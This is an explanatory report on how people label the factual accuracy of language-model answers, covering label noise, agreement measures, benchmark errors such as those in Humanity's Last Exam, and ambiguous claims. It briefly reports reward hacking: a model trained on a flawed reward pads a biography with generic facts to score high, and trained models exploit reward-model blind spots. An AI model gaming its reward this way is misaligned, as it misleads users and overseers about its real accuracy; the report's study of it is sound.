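# Human labelling of factual accuracy: why claims are hard to check and what citations change

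## Factuality labels and the cost of noise in them

Factuality labelling is the work of judging whether the statements in a language model's answers are true. Companies and research groups pay people to do it, because models write fluent sentences whether or not they have the facts right, and because any automatic method of catching the errors needs human judgements to test it against. Those judgements often differ. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, describe a sentence from a collection of machine-written news summaries, which a labeller had to compare with the news story behind it. Between them the sentence and the story used two names, "Red Devils" and "United". A labeller who knows that both mean the football club Manchester United will mark the sentence as backed by the story. A labeller who does not follow football may well mark it as not backed, after reading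 the same two texts with the same care. (In the recorded case the better-informed reader was an automatic checker and the human was the one likely to miss the link, but two people can part in the same way.)

A *claim* is a statement, usually a sentence or part of one, that a labeller judges on its own. A *labeller* is a person who assigns labels, often called an "annotator" or "rater" in the literature. A *factuality label* is a judgement that a claim is true, false or undecidable when checked against the world. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) split 170 model answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media into 1,913 claims, about 11 per answer. Labellers marked one of these, "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee," as refuted as of 15 February 2026, citing a page which states that users currently pay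 nothing. The label includes a date because Japan could introduce a fee later.

A *support label* is a judgement of whether a given source backs a claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. The football dispute was over a support label. A source can back a false claim if it is outdated, and it is common for a reliable source not to mention a true claim at all. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic verifier over claims from model-written biographies, once against web search results and once against the subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia backed only about two fifths of the claims that the web results had backed.

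*Label noise* is the difference between the labels a project collects and the labels it would get by applying its criterion correctly. The correct label can itself be unclear. In the football case, it depends on whether labellers may use outside knowledge, which instructions do not always specify. A *shared error* occurs when labellers make the same mistake and so agree on a wrong label.

### What noise does to each use of the labels

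Developers use factuality labels to train models, score them on benchmarks, and validate automatic checkers. In training, the labels usually act through a *reward model*, which learns from human judgements to score answers. Its scores then steer the training of another model, so a wrong label can harm both models. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that training the second model amplifies the errors, because that model exploits the reward model's blind spots.

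In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) measured how noise affects both a reward model and a model trained against it. They took a curated set of paired answers, with labels marking the better answer in each pair, and flipped some of the labels at random. The reward model's accuracy on a separate test fell from 83.85% with no labels flipped to 69.41% with 20% flipped and 60.60% with 40% flipped, where guessing would score 50%. In a simulation, a model trained against a clean reward model reached a win rate of 74.3%, while one trained against a reward model with 30% noise reached 48.7%.

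Added noise does more harm when labels are already noisy. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a small model on noisy preference pairs without a separate reward model. Ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped a little at 45% noise, which may explain why developers tolerate poor labels.

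*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Replacing a quarter of the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on a standard test from 0.843 to 0.804, and replacing half lowered it to 0.757. Part of the gap between these results and those of Zhang and colleagues comes from how the noise is measured. A random replacement is sometimes correct by chance, so replacing half of a set of two-way labels makes only about a quarter of them wrong. Different models and data probably account for some of the rest.

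All of these experiments concern preferences between whole answers, where accuracy is one consideration among several, so they are indirect evidence about factuality labels. They also mostly add random noise, the kind least likely to teach a model a consistent bad habit. Amatya and colleagues provide an example of a consistent scoring fault. They trained a model on a reward that credited any claim supported by evidence, whether or not the claim was relevant. When asked for the biography of a garden designer it could not identify, the model gave general facts about garden designers and scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality.

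Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that label errors may average out over many training examples, but every label in a benchmark serves as the correct answer. Publishers also tend to freeze the labels at release, and later benchmarks copy them, errors included. One reference answer the audit found, on business etiquette in Japan, includes the advice that "women are expected to take the lead in business meetings".

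If a share e of two-way benchmark labels is wrong at random, a model that is right with frequency t scores t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e. A perfect model scores 1 − e, and the gap between any two models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. Random errors therefore make close calls harder, but on average they don't change the ranking. Systematic reordering requires some models to share the labels' errors, which does seem to happen. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared nine models on original and expert-corrected labels, and DeBERTa-v3 fell from second-best on the original labels to second-worst on the corrected ones. The experimenters had fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 but used the large language models without further training, so it had plausibly learned some of the labellers' habits. Land and Bikel likewise found a reward model that agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged as wrong, against 38%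 for its peers.

Automatic checkers are programs, now usually language models, that label claims without a person. Researchers validate a checker by comparing its output with human labels, so every disagreement counts against the checker, even where the human was wrong. To find out how often this happens, Seo and colleagues had four language models label 1,749 items from 14 datasets. On 344 items, at least one model contradicted the human label with reasoning that three model judges accepted. People then reviewed those 344 and found 117 wrong human labels, 159 ambiguous items, and only 68 on which the model was wrong. After the clean-up, a small specialised checker called MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth among nine checkers.

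The 117 wrong labels are 6.7% of the collection, and the true figure is probably higher, since items never reached review if all four models repeated the human's mistake. The new ranking also deserves some caution, because a review that starts from language models' objections will tend to favour language models. The researchers reduced this bias by leaving the four objecting models out of the ranking, but closely related models stayed in. Few validation studies take even these precautions. *Verify with Caution* (2025), which criticises automatic checkers, concedes that its analysis assumes highly accurate human labels with little ambiguity.

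### Measuring agreement

Measuring label noise directly requires already having the correct labels, so most projects report agreement, which they can compute from the labels alone. *Raw agreement* is the percentage of claims to which two labellers give the same label. It overstates labellers' reliability when one label dominates, because two people who mark nearly every claim as supported will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the claims.

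*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) gives the definition as

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe),

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement to expect by chance from each labeller's own habits. To get Pe, take the share of claims to which the first labeller gives a label, multiply it by the share to which the other labeller gives the same label, and add up these products over all the labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

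If two labellers agree on 90 of 100 claims, their kappa depends on how many claims they mark as supported.

| | Each marks half as supported | Each marks nine in ten as supported |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "supported" | 45 | 85 |
| Both say "not supported" | 45 | 5 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement (Pe) | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44 |

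The lower figure is fair because unsupported claims are usually the ones the project is trying to find, and the labellers agree on them less often in the lopsided set. When one labeller says "not supported", the other agrees 45 times out of 50 in the balanced set but 5 times out of 10 in the lopsided set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. By that rule, the same 90% agreement would be borderline strong in the balanced set and below acceptable in the lopsided set.

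Real data can be more extreme. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared how two companies' AI systems failed on 7,763 items, sorting each failure by the stage at which it occurred. The classifications matched on 95.1% of the items, but kappa was only 0.29 because the first stage accounted for about 96% of each company's failures.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) stresses that kappa's "chance" baseline depends on a particular model of how labellers would behave without any real agreement, and that other coefficients use other models. One of these, Gwet's AC1, stays high when one label is much more common than the others, but it measures a different quantity and does not correct the kappa estimate. It seems safest to report raw agreement and the share of each label alongside any coefficient.

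*Krippendorff's alpha* is calculated from disagreement as α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random among the claims. It is practical because it works with any number of labellers, allows for claims that some of them skipped, and can treat small disagreements on an ordered scale as less serious than large ones. For two labellers with similar labelling habits and a two-way label, alpha is almost equal to kappa. The two sets in the table have alphas of 0.80 and 0.45.

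All of these measures depend on the claims being labelled as well as on the labellers. In *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark of claims written by models in four languages, kappa between two human labellers rose from 0.797 to 0.922 after the researchers removed the samples with ambiguous claims. Kappa rose because the remaining samples were easier to label, so a high kappa on a filtered benchmark is weak evidence of how the same people would do on unfiltered model output.

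### What noise costs

Agreement can tell a project roughly how many extra labels it has to buy. Suppose that the label is two-way, that half of the claims are true, and that each labeller independently flips the correct label with probability p. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement is

a = (1 − p)² + p² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

Suppose a researcher estimates the share of true claims in a model's output from one label per claim. Flipped labels pull the observed share towards one half, so a true share t appears as p + (1 − 2p)t. To recover t, the researcher subtracts p and divides by 1 − 2p, which magnifies the sampling error by 1/(1 − 2p). In a balanced set, the observed share is still one half, so this magnification is the only change to the sampling error. Because the error falls with the square root of the number of labels, matching the precision of clean labels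 takes 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many. Since (1 − 2p)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = 2a − 1, this multiplier equals 1/(2a − 1).

| Raw agreement (a) | Error rate of each labeller (p) | Labels needed per clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.25 |
| 80% | 11% | 1.67 |
| 70% | 18% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 28% | 5 |

At 70% agreement, a project that would otherwise need 1,000 clean labels needs 2,500. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim to have three labellers check it from scratch. At that price per claim, the extra 1,500 labels would cost about $11,250.

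In a balanced set, where chance agreement is one half, 2a − 1 equals kappa. As long as the flips are independent and equally likely in both directions, kappa is the fraction of the variation in the labels that comes from real differences between the claims, and the multiplier is 1/κ whether or not the set is balanced. The lopsided set in the earlier table, with 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.44, therefore needs about 2.25 times as many labels, rather than the 1.25 times given by the balanced formula.

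These figures are a best case. They assume that the researcher knows p, that p is the same for every labeller and every claim, and, most importantly, that labellers err independently. In practice, people err more on hard claims, so they tend to err on the same ones. Suppose labellers are always right on nine claims in ten and toss a coin on the tenth. They will agree 95% of the time, and the formula will give an error rate of about 2.6% when the true rate is 5%.

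The calculation fails when labellers share an error, because more labels do not remove it. Suppose that all labellers accept the same false claims, and that these make up 5% of the set. The estimated share of true claims is then five points too high. Going from 1,000 labels to 10,000 cuts the random error from about 1.6 points to 0.5 but does not change the five-point error. Agreement between labellers does not reveal the problem, since people who make the same mistake count as agreeing. When two further labellers rechecked 50 of the claims collected by Niwa and colleagues, all three sets of labels matched on 94%. But the recheckers worked from the same passages as the original labellers, so the figure shows that people read the passages alike and could not have revealed errors in the passages themselves.

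So buying more labels is a partial remedy at best. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which had people compare summaries, similarly concluded that averaging over more labels did not resolve all the practical difficulties of an ambiguous task, and that designing a less ambiguous task seemed better where possible.

OpenAI proposed a redesign of this sort for a model that answers questions by browsing the web. The model would cite its sources, and labellers would judge whether those sources support the claim. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues argued in *WebGPT* (2021) that this would make the labels more accurate and less noisy, because it is easier to specify an unambiguous procedure for checking a claim against sources than for judging whether an arbitrary claim is true.

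## Technical claims: when the labeller lacks the knowledge or the time

A technical claim can be definitely true or false and still be hard to label. Suppose a model writes that "people with stage 3 chronic kidney disease should not take metformin", a common diabetes drug. A labeller has to understand the claim, find evidence and weigh it. A labeller can fail at any one of these steps while managing the other two.

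To understand the claim, the labeller needs to know that doctors grade kidney disease by how fast the kidneys filter blood, and that stage 3 means a filtration rate between 30 and 59 millilitres a minute (adjusted for body size). It also helps to know that the kidneys clear metformin from the body, so the drug can build up when they work poorly. Someone without this background can still search for pages with the same words, but will probably pass over a drug label that states its limit as a filtration rate and never mentions "stage 3".

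The evidence is harder to find because it has changed. Until 2016, the American label ruled out metformin for patients whose blood contained more than a set amount of the waste product creatinine, which excluded many people with stage 3 disease. The Food and Drug Administration then replaced the rule with limits based on filtration rate, but pages that repeat the old rule are still online. A labeller who reads only one of those pages will mark the claim as true, but may find the newer label if given another twenty minutes.

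Under the newer label, metformin is ruled out below a rate of 30, starting it between 30 and 45 is not recommended, and doctors should reassess patients already taking it if their rate falls below 45. The claim is therefore false for stage 3 as a whole, but it would be roughly right if limited to new prescriptions in the lower half of the stage. Two labellers who have found and understood the label might still disagree over whether the model's sentence is false or just too sweeping.

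### Specialists and non-specialists

Extra time mainly helps a labeller find evidence. An experiment with exam questions suggests that it helps less when the labeller doesn't understand the claim. In *GPQA*, Rein and colleagues (2024) gave difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to specialists in the subject and to capable people from other fields. The non-specialists had unrestricted web access and spent a long time on each question, yet they scored far below the specialists, who also missed many. The question writers tried to write questions that a search engine could not answer, so the gap is probably wider than it would be for ordinary claims, which an outsider can often check by finding the right page.

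The natural response is to give each claim to someone who works in the field. For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya and colleagues (2024) had specialists write questions from their own areas and then judge models' answers claim by claim. This is hard to do at scale. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of claims in long research reports written by AI systems, notes that a claim can be much harder to check when it falls even slightly outside a specialist's own area. Few people are qualified to check any given claim, so benchmarks like *ExpertQA* typically have only one or two specialists per example.

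Specialists are also slow. Huang and colleagues say that verifying a single claim can take hours and that one report can contain hundreds of claims. Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim for three labellers, which would not buy much of a specialist's time. A project that hires specialists therefore usually has to ration their time, and the best-documented example of the consequences is a benchmark that specialists wrote themselves.

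### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions for language models. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions, each with a reference answer and a worked solution. Each reference answer is in effect a technical claim that one specialist has made and others have to check.

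Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first tried each question on several language models and could submit it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions, which went on to human reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. The number of questions explains this limit. With one reviewer per question, five minutes on each would take about 1,080 hours, and two hours on each would take 26,000.

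In July 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI systems for science, used human review and AI analysis to compare the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with the published literature. About 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The organisers responded with their own review, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) reported in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Several reviewers looked at questions in biology, chemistry and health, and the original authors could reply to objections. Reviewers disputed about 18% of the answers under this method. When the organisers instead counted every question to which a single reviewer objected, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's.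 Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how many objections are needed to reject an answer.

| Check | Questions | What counts against an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse's audit | Chemistry and biology | Wrong or misleading, judged by published literature | About 29% |
| Organisers' review, strict count | Biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer dissents | 25% |
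| Organisers' review, full process | Biology, chemistry and health | Dispute survives several reviewers and the author's reply | About 18% |
| Organisers' general audit | Sample from all subjects | Dispute survives discussion | 15.4% |

The organisers defend the lower figures mostly by arguing that reviewers can miss the evidence for a correct answer. In several cases, confirming the answer depended on a decades-old paper or a basic concept that one reviewer knew and the others had missed. Some questions also draw on the contributors' own experiments, which an outsider can't look up. An audit based on published literature will therefore count some correct answers as unsupported. However, the contributors who replied to objections had an interest in keeping their questions, since acceptance brought co-authorship and, for the best 550 questions, a cash prize. The true rate for these subjects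 could plausibly lie anywhere between the organisers' figure and FutureHouse's.

The 15.4% figure for the whole exam is also uncertain. It comes from audits in which students at leading American universities fully solved a sample of questions, then resolved any disagreements with the organisers and the question authors. The organisers' 2026 article gives the sample size as 200 questions, while Phan and colleagues give 300. With 200 questions, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way. If every disputed answer were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%.

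*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger effort, reviewed all 2,500 questions and left more than a quarter of them unresolved. Outside specialists first judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several language models then attempted each question repeatedly, to show where they persistently disagreed with the reference answer, and in-house experts made the final decision. The experts passed 668 questions (27%) unchanged and another 1,143 (46%) after two independent teams had proposed repairs. They left the remaining 689 (28%) as uncertain.

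The 46% is not the share of answers that were wrong, because ten of the 19 kinds of defect on the team's list concern only the worked solution, and some are as minor as a redundant step or a slip in notation. The uncertain questions are more informative. Zhai and colleagues classed a question as uncertain when settling it would have required an authoritative outside reference, expertise they did not have, or the end of a dispute between experts. Some of the 689 are in this group because the team was cautious with subjects that lack a clear way to verify an answer. Even so, after two rounds of work by specialists helped by models, more than a quarter of the answers were neither confirmed nor corrected.

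Eight language models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the team had found a faulty question or answer. These gains are some evidence that the corrections are right. However, the team had used models' answers to help find the faults, which weakens the evidence because the method itself produced some of the gain. The team is also part of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models and has an interest in how models are scored on hard tests.

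All of these error rates probably overstate how often specialists are wrong about ordinary claims in their field, because the exam favoured questions that models got wrong. A question with a wrong reference answer will almost always pass that filter, since even a model that solves it correctly will be marked wrong. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer, nearly all of those 2,100 would pass, and they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. (This is a rough estimate, since many attempts were probably reworked versions of the same question.) The reviewers were then expected to catch these errors within minutes.

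The same thing can happen when a project sends specialists only the claims that a model got "wrong". These claims are harder than average, and more of them have faulty labels.

### Fact-checkers who agree only moderately

Exam questions show what happens when specialists have too little time. *NewsBench*, a May 2026 benchmark of AI answers about politics and current affairs, shows what happens when people have relevant knowledge and can look things up. Most of its claims don't need a technical education to understand, so disagreement comes largely from finding and weighing evidence.

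Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, recruited subject specialists with fact-checking experience. A model first split each answer into claims and removed any that were compound, too vague to verify or unfaithful to the answer. The specialists then checked each remaining claim against outside sources, with access to the user's question, the full answer and the date the model wrote it. They were told to label a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and to label everything else "true", including ambiguous claims and matters of legitimate disagreement.

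Krippendorff's alpha between the specialists was 0.47 on about 200 claims that the team had used to develop its guidelines, and 0.39 on about 300 fresh ones. The confidence intervals overlap (0.36 to 0.58 and 0.26 to 0.51), so the difference may be due to chance. Experts on the same project agreed much more in other tasks, reaching 0.83 on fresh material when sorting cited sources into six types and 0.72 when judging whether an answer was politically neutral. The neutrality judgements followed a detailed flowchart, whereas a fact-checker has to decide how far to search and how much evidence is enough, which may explain why people agreed more about neutrality than about truth.

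The imbalance between true and false claims may also explain some of the gap, since only 20% of the claims in the fresh set were false. If each specialist marked about a fifth of the claims false, an alpha of 0.39 means they agreed on about 80% of the claims, but when one marked a claim false, the other agreed only about half the time.

Wilde and colleagues asked for the specialists' reasoning as well as their labels, and concluded that most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly describe the structure of the UN Security Council as having a serious legitimacy deficit. Two people can find the same speeches and resolutions and disagree about whether they are enough to justify "most states".

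The labelling rule probably also caused errors. It tells specialists to mark a claim "true" whether they searched briefly and found nothing against it or searched thoroughly and confirmed it, and the data doesn't distinguish the two cases. Hurried labellers will pass false claims under this rule, and many of these errors will be made by more than one labeller. When the specialists disagreed on the fresh claims, a more senior expert chose the final label, so those labels depend on a third person's judgement.

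### When a checker and a person disagree

Automatic checkers now disagree with human labellers often enough that several groups have re-examined disputed claims to see who was right. Wei and colleagues did this early on for SAFE, the checker they described in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one and uses a language model to judge the results. The researchers compared its verdicts with existing labels from crowd workers, then judged a sample of the disagreements themselves, with full use of the internet. They sided with SAFE much more often than with the crowd workers.

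What this establishes depends on some simple bookkeeping. Suppose that every claim is either true or false, that the person and the checker disagree on a share d of the claims, and that the checker is right in a share m of those disputes. The person is right in the remaining 1 − m. There is also some share s of the claims on which both give the same wrong label. Then

person's error rate = dm + s,

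checker's error rate = d(1 − m) + s.

Settling the disputes gives an estimate of m, the share of disputes in which the checker is right, but not of s, the share of all claims that both sides get wrong, because nobody rechecks the claims on which they agreed. If they disagree on 20% of claims (d) and the checker is right in 60% of the disputes, the person is wrong on at least 12% of all claims and the checker on at least 8%. The actual rates could be much higher, because s adds to both. The difference between them is d(2m − 1), or four percentage points here, whatever the value of s. A fair review of the disputes can therefore show which side is more accurate on a set of claims, and by how much, but not whether either is accurate.

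The crowd workers compared with SAFE had judged claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the developers could use the whole web. Some of the workers' "errors" will therefore have been correct judgements about what Wikipedia supported. The result is good evidence against treating those crowd labels as the truth about the world, but weaker evidence that the workers were careless or incapable.

OpenAI reported a similar check in the system card for GPT-5 (2025), which describes the model's testing. The company used an automatic grader to find factual errors in the model's answers and asked people to assess the same claims independently. It then inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. A grader that finds more real errors can still be less accurate overall if it also flags many correct claims. OpenAI was also judging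 its own grader, a weakness this check shares with SAFE's.

The specialists' labels suggested that NewsBench's automatic judge called too many true claims false. To check whether the labels were wrong, a senior fact-checker reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had flagged as false and the specialists had marked as true. Wilde and colleagues report that in 60% of these cases the judge was either correct or had found a meaningful ambiguity with an identifiable flaw in the wording or the evidence. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some were still in force.

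The 60% covers only the disputed claims that the reviewer checked, so it is not the specialists' overall error rate. They may have been right about nearly all of the other claims. The 60% also combines clear mistakes with ambiguous claims, and the specialists had instructions to mark ambiguous claims as true, so at least some of those labels were correct under the rule. In the other 40% of the reviewed cases, the judge's flag was unjustified.

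The review also left out claims that the specialists had marked as false and the judge had passed. Without those, m is unknown for the disputes as a whole, and the result cannot show whether the judge was more accurate than the specialists. Wilde and colleagues add that roughly 85% of all the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible, but that figure counts a verdict as correct whenever the specialists agreed with it, and both could have been wrong.

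A reviewer might do better than the original labeller, even with no more expertise, because the reviewer starts with a specific objection to check. Someone checking the claim about Iran from scratch has to think of everything that might be wrong with it, while a reviewer who has been told that certain restrictions remain in force only has to look those up, and can spend more time weighing the evidence. But an objection that is plausible and wrong could mislead the reviewer, particularly in a technical field where the reviewer would struggle to think of a reply. It would help to give reviewers the case for both sides without saying which came from the machine, and to mix in claims on which nobody had disagreed.

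A more direct test is to hide claims with known answers among the others to be labelled. Huang and colleagues found that PhD-level specialists working unaided in their own fields labelled only 60.8% of such claims correctly.

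## Subjective and vague claims: when it is unclear what would make the claim true

A labeller with enough time and training can settle the metformin claim, because the drug's label gives the limits as numbers. Time and training help less with a claim such as "remote work lowers productivity". Two labellers could read every study on the subject, agree on what each found, and still label the claim differently because they take it to mean different things.

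A claim is *underspecified* when it leaves out a time, place or scope that it needs. "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in Britain but false in the United States, as Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*. A claim is *ambiguous* when its words can mean more than one thing. "Remote workers cost less" could mean that employers pay them lower wages or that employers save on office space. A claim is *vague* when it uses a word with borderline cases. "Many firms have gone remote" is plainly true if 80% of firms have done so and plainly false if 1% have, but no fact about firms settles whether 15% is "many". A claim is *subjective* when its truth depends on tastes or standards on which people can reasonably differ, as in "working from home is a miserable way to spend a career".

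Underspecified, ambiguous, vague and subjective claims differ in what would settle a disagreement between two labellers. If a claim is underspecified, the missing detail would settle it. If it is ambiguous, the labellers need to know which reading the writer meant, and with a model's answer they have to infer this from the user's question and the surrounding text. If it is vague, no further fact helps, and somebody has to choose a cut-off. Choosing a standard would also settle a subjective claim, but the standard is usually what the labellers disagree about. There is no sharp line between vague and subjective claims. For example, "effective" is vague when doctors dispute how many patients a drug has to help, and closer to subjective when they dispute whether the relief is worth the side effects.

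### Rewriting one claim until two people can check it

"Remote work lowers productivity" is underspecified because it omits whose work, where and when. It is ambiguous because "productivity" could mean output per hour or output per worker, and vague because "remote" could mean one day a week at home or five. The rewriting below removes these problems one at a time, using a trial at Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency.

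| Version of the claim | What the change settles |
|---|---|
| Remote work lowers productivity. | (Original) |
| Remote work lowered productivity among call-centre staff at Ctrip in 2011. | Group, place and time |
| Working from home four days a week lowered productivity among these staff, compared with working in the office. | What counts as "remote", and the comparison |
| Working from home four days a week lowered the number of calls these staff handled per minute of work. | Which meaning of "productivity" |
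| In Ctrip's trial, staff randomly assigned to work from home handled fewer calls per minute, by any margin, than staff assigned to the office. | What evidence shows a cause, and how large a drop counts |

Bloom, Liang and colleagues (2015) found in *Does Working from Home Work?* that home workers handled about 4% more calls per minute. The home workers also took fewer breaks and sick days, so their total output rose by about 13%. A claim that home working "raised productivity by more than a tenth" would therefore be true if productivity means output per worker, but false if it means output per minute. If the claim specified output per minute, two labellers with the trial report should both label it false.

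The choice of place matters even more. In *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development*, Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023) ran a similar trial with data-entry workers in India and found that they were about 18% less productive at home. A labeller who found only this trial could reasonably mark the original claim as true.

The last version in the table is easy to check, but it describes one company, whereas the model made a general claim. A general version might be "in most randomised trials, people assigned to work from home produced less per hour". Checking that would take a literature review, and labellers could still disagree about which trials to include. Call-centre output is also easy to measure, because anyone can count calls. Measuring the output of designers or researchers means judging what good work is worth, which is subjective however detailed the claim is.

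### Telling facts from opinions

Many labelling projects ask people to filter out statements of opinion before judging whether the rest are true. Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* gives some idea of how well untrained people do this. In early 2018 Pew, an American polling organisation, showed 5,035 adults statements about policy and current events. It asked them to call a statement factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not they thought it accurate. Pew had classed five statements as factual (all accurate), five as opinions and two as borderline.

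A majority of respondents correctly classified at least three of the five factual statements and at least three of the five opinions. A person guessing at random would get at least three of five right half the time. About a quarter got most or all of them wrong.

Political sympathies affected the answers. Among Democrats, 89% classed "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as factual, compared with 63% of Republicans. But 37% of Democrats also classed as factual the statement that a $15 minimum wage "is essential for the health of the U.S. economy", compared with 17% of Republicans. Respondents overwhelmingly thought the statements they called factual were accurate, and they usually disagreed with the factual statements they mistook for opinions.

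Many people seem to have used "opinion" to mean "I don't accept this", despite careful wording meant to prevent it. If labellers did the same, they would label true claims they disliked as opinions. Those claims would then be left out of the accuracy score, and nobody would notice the mistake.

Some answers that Pew counted as wrong are defensible, however. The minimum-wage statement makes a prediction about the economy, and a respondent who thought economists could test it was arguably following the instructions. Pew also classed "Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient" as an opinion, though it is at least partly a vague claim about how often government is wasteful and inefficient. One of the borderline statements was "Voter fraud across the U.S. has undermined the results of our elections". Investigators can count cases of fraud, but whether the cases "undermined" the results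 depends on the standard applied. A labeller who must give such a sentence a single label has to decide which part matters. Trained labellers with written examples would probably do better than the public did in a quick survey, but examples can't remove this problem.

### Disagreement over what the evidence shows

Thorne and colleagues collected a large set of claims from questions that people typed into a search engine. Crowd workers turned yes-or-no questions into statements, changing as little of the wording as possible. Other workers then marked each section of a relevant Wikipedia article as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral, without using outside knowledge. If either of the first two labellers found evidence in a section, three more people labelled it.

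For about 15% of the claims, at least one section supported the claim and another refuted it, typically because the answer varied by place or time, as with the drinking age. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two labellers after correcting for chance, was only 0.36. It was 0.52 for the opening sections of articles, probably because introductions address the main point more directly.

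Carelessness explains little of this disagreement. The researchers reviewed more than 12,000 of the labelling tasks and found that labellers had broken the guidelines in about 3% of them, not counting cases where the reviewers had a different opinion. Labellers split between "supports" and "refutes" on 6,248 sections, and between one of those verdicts and "neutral" about five times as often. They mostly disagreed about whether a passage had enough information to support or refute the claim, much as the specialists on NewsBench disagreed about how strictly to judge.

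One claim in the collection was "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." According to the matching Wikipedia passage, the difference is that the sweet kind has added sweet basil. Two labellers could both read this passage correctly and still disagree, because one who takes "the same" to mean the same for practical purposes might say it supports the claim, while one who takes the words literally would say it refutes the claim.

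The team published a final version of the dataset as *AmbiFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) and used it to study which features of language go with disagreement among labellers. They disagreed more when a claim was underspecified, and when they had to infer an answer because the evidence made the claim likely without stating it. Anyone running a labelling project can therefore often spot the troublesome claims from their wording before paying for labels. The findings also suggest that majority voting is a poor way to settle these claims. If three labellers assume that the drinking-age claim is about Britain and two assume America, the vote reflects which country more of them had in mind.

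### Do professional fact-checkers agree?

Journalists who check politicians' statements face the same difficulty, and researchers have argued for over a decade about how consistently they handle it. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it contained only one, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events happen. They argued that fact-checkers wrongly assume facts are unambiguous and not open to political debate.

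Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn on organisations that do not check facts regularly or consistently. She reported a high level of consistency in her own study of advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 American presidential campaigns. For the same two elections, a table in the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* gives agreement rates of between 95% and 100% among three leading fact-checkers.

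In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) replied to Amazeen that a shared political bias could explain agreement among fact-checkers as easily as shared access to the truth. He also complained that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes, such as what drives an economic trend.

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but less on statements in the middle of the scale. The abstract of her 2017 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a kappa of 0.52, far below the near-perfect agreement on campaign advertisements.

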